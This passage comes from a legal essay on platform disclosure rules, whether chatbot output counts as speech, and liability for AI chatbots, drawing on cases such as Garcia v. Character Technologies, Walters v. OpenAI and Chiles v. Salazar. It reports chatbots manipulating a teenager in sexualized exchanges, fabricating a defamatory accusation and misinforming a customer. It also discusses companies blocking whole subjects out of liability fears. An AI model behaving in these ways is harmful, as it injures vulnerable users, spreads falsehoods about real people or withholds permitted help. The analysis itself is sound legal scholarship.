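MacCarthy has answered part of Goldman's case. In the Lawfare article, he agreed that courts would probably strike down a law making newspapers, parade organizers or cable operators publish their editorial standards. But he argued that social media companies are different because they present themselves as open to anyone who follows the rules, so hiding or ignoring those rules deceives customers. He relied on a federal appeals court decision about internet providers, which held that a company has no First Amendment right to promise neutral service and then deliver something else. *Moody* weakened this distinction two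 years later by comparing feeds to newspapers and parades. But the majority also cited *Zauderer*, which suggests it didn't think the comparison ruled out every disclosure duty.

He has also proposed safeguards against political pressure. In *How online platform transparency can improve content moderation and algorithmic performance*, published by Brookings, he wrote that the agency should be independent of the administration, answer to the courts and have no power to second-guess content decisions. An industry body could settle users' disputes, as one does for American stockbrokers. In his working paper, he also proposed barring the agency from using the information it collects to favor a political side.

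These safeguards would limit what the agency could order, but much of the pressure Goldman fears is informal. MacCarthy wants disclosure to put pressure on companies. In the same Brookings article, he discussed the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which guards can see into every cell, and noted that such observation exerts "quasi-coercive pressure" to conform. He thinks this pressure is wrong for private individuals but useful for powerful companies. But a governor or a member of Congress can also use a public report to threaten a company without going through the agency.

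Barring the agency from second-guessing content decisions also conflicts with making companies do what they say. If a platform promises to remove harassment, the agency can't tell whether it kept the promise without deciding which posts were harassment. The Eleventh Circuit rejected Florida's requirement that platforms apply their standards consistently, and MacCarthy accepted that enforcing consistency might raise constitutional problems. The agency would face less constitutional risk if it pursued only broken promises it could prove without judging individual posts, such as an advertised appeals process that doesn't exist.

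### Content-neutral limits

MacCarthy has also considered measures that go further than disclosure but stop short of controlling speech. One, suggested by a participant at the Georgetown symposium, would let the government recall an amplification technique that proved harmful, as the Food and Drug Administration can recall a dangerous drug. Another, Senator Amy Klobuchar's proposed NUDGE Act, would have the National Science Foundation look for "content neutral" restrictions on algorithms that might reduce the spread of harmful material. He also mentioned "pre-bunking", or preparing people for misinformation before they encounter it.

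He wouldn't require any of these yet because "we don't know enough". He wrote that mandating particular remedies without better evidence would be "pointless and maybe dangerous", so he wants disclosure and research to come first. Waiting would also help in court, since judges expect the government to show that a restriction on speech will work and that milder measures won't.

However, evidence isn't enough to uphold a law whose purpose is to suppress certain speech. The Arkansas law on addictive design also banned features that lead users to buy drugs, develop eating disorders or attempt suicide. The trial court treated those three bans as content-based because platforms would have to change which posts they showed. Recalling a ranking technique because it spreads hate speech would face the same objection, and so might Klobuchar's bill if its restrictions were aimed at "harmful material".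 A recall would be more likely to survive if it were ordered because the technique keeps teenagers awake. Mandatory pre-bunking raises a different problem because the platform would have to deliver a message chosen by the government. In 2025 a Colorado judge found that a similar duty, to inform young users about the effects of social media, was probably unconstitutional, partly because the state could have informed them itself.

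The Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *TikTok v. Garland* shows how much a legislature can do under intermediate scrutiny. The Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The Court assumed that the law burdened speech, but it applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress was worried about China's access to data on some 170 million American users, regardless of what those users said. It also deferred to Congress's judgment about future risks. The government also argued that China might secretly manipulate what users saw, but the Court found that Congress would have passed the law over the data alone. A very heavy burden on speech can therefore survive if the reason for it is unrelated to content. The Court stressed that its ruling was narrow, and few platforms are under a foreign adversary's control.

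*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* concerned a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check visitors' ages. The Court extended intermediate scrutiny to this law, even though it singles out sexual content, and upheld it over the dissent of three justices who wanted strict scrutiny. The majority reasoned that minors have no right to see this material and that the burden on adults is incidental. The ruling doesn't help MacCarthy much with hate speech or disinformation, most of which is legal for people of any age.

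A more recent decision may help him more. In August 2026 a federal trial judge in California found that several platforms had not shown that their personalized feeds were protected expression, because the feeds only predicted what would keep each user engaged. MacCarthy's disclosure rules would produce evidence on this point by requiring companies to reveal what their algorithms are designed to achieve. If other courts agree with the judge, legislatures could restrict some engagement techniques without satisfying even intermediate scrutiny. But this was an early ruling by one trial court, and many feeds also apply the company's content standards, which *Moody* protects.

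The ruling also makes it easier to defend a right to switch off personalized ranking and see posts in chronological order. The Eleventh Circuit rejected Florida's version of this right in 2022 because it interfered with the platforms' own expression. MacCarthy disagreed and thought it would be ironic if Americans had less control over their feeds than people in Europe and China. This right probably has the best chance in court of the measures he has discussed that go beyond disclosure, because it applies to posts on every subject and leaves the choice to the user.

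## AI output as speech and liability for chatbots

In *Moody*, the Supreme Court majority protected feeds shaped by a platform's own content standards, but it did not decide whether the First Amendment also covers feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do online. Illinois relied on that open question in a suit against TikTok, according to the JOLT Digest, a publication of Harvard's law and technology journal. The state argued that TikTok's recommendations express nothing because the algorithm only tries to keep people watching, whatever the videos are about, and it overcame TikTok's First Amendment defense at the first stage of the case. The August 2026 California decision on personalized feeds followed similar reasoning.

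Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised another doubt in a separate opinion, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials*. She reasoned that if people decide to remove posts promoting some candidate and write an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects their choice even if software does most of the deleting. But she asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, work out what is hateful. Justice Alito, joined by Thomas and Gorsuch, asked whether AI decisions that even the programmers can't explain are as expressive as human ones. Barrett's doubt matters because hers was one of only five votes for the majority's discussion of the main feeds.

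Both justices were writing about software that sorts posts written by people. A chatbot composes its own text, so it is even harder to say whose expression it is. A federal judge in Florida faced that question in 2025.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024. He had spent months in intimate, sexualized exchanges with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to AI characters. The chatbot was modeled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, which had helped develop the technology.

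The companies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. By her account, they relied mainly on users' right to receive the chatbot's words rather than their own right to publish them. In May 2025 she agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights, but she declined to rule so early in the case that the chatbot's output is speech. She thought the defendants had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining how they were alike, and she found Barrett's questions instructive. She let the product liability claims continue where they concerned defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas it conveyed.

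Goldman, the law professor who opposes mandatory disclosure, thought both steps were wrong. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he wrote that speech means stringing words together, so the judge should have asked who was speaking. He also called the line between an app's defects and its ideas "illusory", because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does.

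Dobson Santiago, in *The Listener's First Amendment*, defends that line but concedes that it is hardest to draw in the cases that matter most. A lawnmower without a blade guard is defective whatever it communicates. If a company builds a chatbot to hold a lonely teenager's attention with manipulative language, the defect is the language itself. Missing age checks are closer to the missing blade guard, so Garcia's claim about them was stronger than her complaints about particular conversations.

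No appeals court resolved the disagreement. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the suit (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the agreement "in principle" covered several suits. Conway's order is therefore one trial judge's refusal to decide the question early, and no other court has to follow it.

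### Who has a free speech right in a chatbot's answer

TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, filed a brief in *Garcia* arguing that a language model's output should not count as speech because it lacks human intent and comes from statistical methods applied to training data. Peter Salib, a law professor, defends the same conclusion in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology dispute this view in a joint brief. They point out that people shape a model's answers at many stages. Developers choose the training data, write standing instructions, and may tell human raters during training to reward answers that match the scientific consensus on climate change. Users write the prompts. FIRE similarly argues that the rights at stake belong to developers and users, not to the machine.

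This argument works better for a model's general tendencies than for individual sentences. A developer that trains a model to give answers consistent with climate science has chosen what the model will output on that subject, but has made no comparable choice about the wording of a reply to a particular teenager.

The case for users' rights avoids this problem. Dobson Santiago relies on *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda. The people who wanted the mail had First Amendment claims of their own, even though the senders included foreign governments whose claims were doubtful. A chatbot's user could have a similar claim even if nobody counts as the speaker. EFF also warns that the government could ban chatbots that criticize it if their output had no protection. This risk is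 a strong reason to give the output some protection, but it doesn't show that companies should escape liability when the output injures someone.

Supporters of protection disagree about how much regulation it rules out. In TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment*, a summary of the think tank's longer paper, Barthold argued that bans on AI companions for minors and sweeping bans on expert advice from AI would fail strict scrutiny. The longer paper, *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), says AI companies should take the tragic cases extremely seriously, but warns courts not to abandon free speech principles to reach a sympathetic result.

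In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, Lyons (2026) agreed that many outputs are protected speech. A week later, in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, Lyons added that courts and regulators can still address harm by punishing output that falls outside the First Amendment's protection, as they can with human speech. EFF also accepts regulation tailored to the harm.

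### MacCarthy's liability rule

MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, proposed that a company should be liable when its chatbot gives advice, guidance or recommendations that would make a human liable. The company would also have any free speech defense that a human would have. This is close to Lyons's position, although MacCarthy reached it without deciding whether chatbot output is speech. He made the proposal in August 2025, after Reuters reported that an internal Meta policy had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children.

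MacCarthy argued that chatbots have no consciousness or independent agency and so can't be responsible for what they do. He suggested thinking of them as agents of the companies that provide them. As an example, he cited the Air Canada case, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds. The case supports the idea that a company can't disclaim responsibility for its chatbot, but it was an easy case because the chatbot was describing the airline's own policy to a customer and the First Amendment doesn't apply in Canada.

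MacCarthy had earlier proposed a similar test for self-driving cars, arguing that the manufacturer should be liable for an accident that a reasonable human driver would have avoided. That comparison is simpler because drivers all do much the same job, and the law already sets a standard for it. People who give advice range from surgeons to strangers on a bus, and the law holds them to very different standards.

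MacCarthy applied the rule mainly to the professions. Under it, a doctor, therapist or lawyer may use a chatbot but remains liable for any errors, as if no AI had been involved. If a chatbot directly answers a user's legal, medical or mental health question, he would treat the company as practicing without a license. He also suggested that the company should be liable for advice that would be malpractice if it came from a human professional.

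MacCarthy thinks disclaimers should not give AI companies a complete defense. He imagined a car company announcing that its brakes sometimes fail, that it doesn't know why, and that drivers shouldn't rely on them to stop the car. He also noted that AI companies seem to be dropping medical disclaimers, citing a study that found a warning in fewer than 1% of models' answers to medical questions in 2025.

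The brakes example is persuasive, but it changes the standard. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective brake even if it was careful. A human doctor is usually liable for a wrong diagnosis only if the doctor was careless. If a chatbot's provider had to guarantee its answers as a carmaker guarantees brakes, it would owe users more than a human adviser does. MacCarthy endorses both product liability suits and the human comparison, and he sees his principle as a way to understand what the different legal approaches share. But the two standards could produce different results in the same case, and the human standard is easier to reconcile with free speech law.

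### How the rule avoids the speech question

Under MacCarthy's rule, a chatbot's provider would be liable only where the First Amendment would allow a human speaker to be held liable, so a judge wouldn't need to decide whether the chatbot's output is speech. The First Amendment already sets that limit if the output is speech, and the rule gives the provider the same protection if the output isn't speech and the provider has no constitutional defense.

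A Georgia court handled one case in roughly this way. ChatGPT made up a story that named a radio host, Mark Walters, as an embezzler, and he sued OpenAI for defamation. As Dobson Santiago recounts, Judge Tracie Cason applied ordinary defamation law and ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. She found that the statement had no defamatory meaning, that Walters could show neither negligence nor actual malice, and that he could recover no damages. The First Amendment requires public figures to prove actual malice, meaning that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. OpenAI benefited from this requirement without a ruling on whether ChatGPT's output is speech.

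The Walters case also raises a difficulty MacCarthy doesn't address. Many kinds of liability depend on what a speaker knew or intended, but he holds that a chatbot has no mind, and the company's employees usually haven't seen the conversation. If courts consider only what the employees knew, the company will often escape liability where a human speaker would not. If they treat the chatbot as knowing things, they come close to treating it as a person, which MacCarthy rejects. Negligence is a better fit because a court can ask whether a reasonable adviser would have given the answer, and his malpractice and driving examples both use this kind of test.

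The rule also covers only liability for what a chatbot tells someone. If a legislature bans AI therapy services, as Illinois has done, a court may still have to decide whether the First Amendment protects the output. A missing age check has no equivalent in a human adviser, so a claim like the one Garcia made about age checks would have to rest on product liability or consumer protection law.

### The mushroom guide

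In 1988 two people went foraging with *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate mushrooms the book identified as safe, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher, and the Ninth Circuit ruled against them in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). In *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, an article for FIRE, Tone (2026) uses the case to argue that most chatbot answers should be safe from lawsuits.

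The court rejected the product liability claim because product liability law covers tangible things. A reader can sue if a book's binding explodes, but the ideas in the book are not a product. The court rejected the negligence claim because a publisher has no duty to investigate whether a book is accurate. The judges feared that such liability would discourage people from writing about anything that might lead to physical injury, including beekeeping.

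Tone also compares a chatbot to a stranger. In a 1959 Pennsylvania Supreme Court case, a man had taunted a visitor into jumping into a water-filled trench, where the visitor drowned. The court found that the man owed the visitor no duty, because an adult in full possession of his faculties can decide whether to listen. A psychiatrist does owe patients a duty, but Tone thinks the author and the stranger are the right comparisons for most uses of chatbots.

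MacCarthy's rule leaves open which human a chatbot should be compared to. Suppose a user asks a chatbot which edible mushrooms grow in Oregon, and it lists ten species. That is much like consulting a guidebook, and under *Winter* the provider should not be liable for an error. The user then uploads a photograph of a mushroom and asks whether it is safe to feed to the children that night. MacCarthy's words "advice, guidance, or recommendations" fit this answer better than the list, because the chatbot is now advising the user about one meal and the user has said who will eat it. But a paid foraging instructor who gave the wrong answer would probably be liable to the family, while a neighbor who guessed wrong probably would not.

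A court could decide based on the role the company set the chatbot up to play. Garcia's complaint described Character.AI characters labeled "Psychologist" and "Therapist", with claimed expertise in particular treatments. A company that offers such characters has a weak argument for comparing itself to an encyclopedia, though Goldman thought the labels sounded more like gameplay than the marketing of licensed services. A general-purpose assistant that answers a passing question about mushrooms is a harder case.

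*Winter* protected a publisher that hadn't checked a book's contents. An AI company builds the system that composes the answer, and if it claims the answer as its own expression, it looks more like the author. It still may not be liable. Tone notes that courts have also rejected negligence claims over health advice from diet promoters. The photograph differs because it is part of an individual exchange, in which the chatbot has facts about one person's situation that a book never has.

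Tone accepts that the ordinary comparisons may fail when a chatbot coaches someone through a specific crime. A stranger who helps plan a particular bank robbery can't claim free speech protection either. According to Tone, plaintiffs in such cases seek liability for help that they believe would make a human liable. That is nearly MacCarthy's rule. For acts such as breaking into a computer, Tone would apply ordinary tort law to AI developers, and MacCarthy's rule would again treat them much like humans.

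Their larger disagreement is about how cautious AI companies should be. One tracker counts nearly 100 liability suits against AI developers, and Tone fears that broad liability would lead companies to block whole subjects, since they can't review every answer. MacCarthy accepts that for legal, medical and mental health questions, where he wants companies either to make sure that answers are not dangerous or to stop their chatbots from answering. A negligence standard would be less demanding, because a company that tested its model carefully could still defend itself when one answer turned out badly. Users would then be more likely to keep getting useful answers.

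### Licensed advice after *Chiles v. Salazar*

MacCarthy's argument about licensing assumes that the government can control who gives professional advice. Seven months after he published it, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) strengthened the free speech rights of people who give such advice.

Kaley Chiles is a licensed counselor in Colorado who treats clients only by talking with them. A 2019 state law prohibited counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but let them support a minor who was exploring an identity or undergoing a gender transition. Colorado said the law regulated treatment. The Supreme Court held 8–1 that the law, as applied to Chiles's conversations, regulated speech based on its viewpoint. It sent the case back because the lower courts had not applied a strict enough test. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for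 the majority that the First Amendment protects licensed professionals much as it protects everyone else.

*Chiles* leaves states some room to require a license. Gorsuch wrote that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with a professional's qualifications, and that a state's interest in those qualifications doesn't automatically let it dictate the professional's point of view. A law requiring anyone who offers medical treatment to be qualified would not necessarily favor a viewpoint. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, added that viewpoint-neutral rules about speech in doctors' and counselors' offices would raise a harder question and might not require strict scrutiny. Barthold may be right that broad bans on AI advice would face and fail strict scrutiny, but *Chiles* didn't settle that question.

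MacCarthy's version of the argument is too broad because it treats any answer to a medical, legal or mental health question as professional practice. Someone who tells a friend that a fever usually passes in a few days isn't practicing medicine. In *Chiles*, Colorado conceded that life coaches and other people without a license could lawfully give the advice Chiles wanted to give. Under MacCarthy's own rule, a chatbot should be allowed to say anything an unlicensed person may say. The licensing argument is stronger for a service that presents itself as a therapist and takes on users as something like patients.

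His malpractice argument holds up better after *Chiles*. Colorado had compared its law to malpractice suits, and the majority rejected the comparison because a malpractice plaintiff must prove an injury caused by a breach of the professional's duty. In an earlier case, the Court had said that exacting proof requirements of this kind may leave enough "breathing room for protected speech". A court applying MacCarthy's rule to a chatbot would have to keep those requirements, so a wrong answer alone would not establish liability.

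The majority also observed that malpractice law sometimes lets clients consent to treatment that departs from the usual standard of care. That gives disclaimers more weight than the brakes example suggests. An adult who chose to use a chatbot after a clear explanation of its limits might have a weaker claim, although a line of small print would hardly count as consent. A user who never agreed to anything would still have to persuade the court that the provider owed a professional's duty of care.
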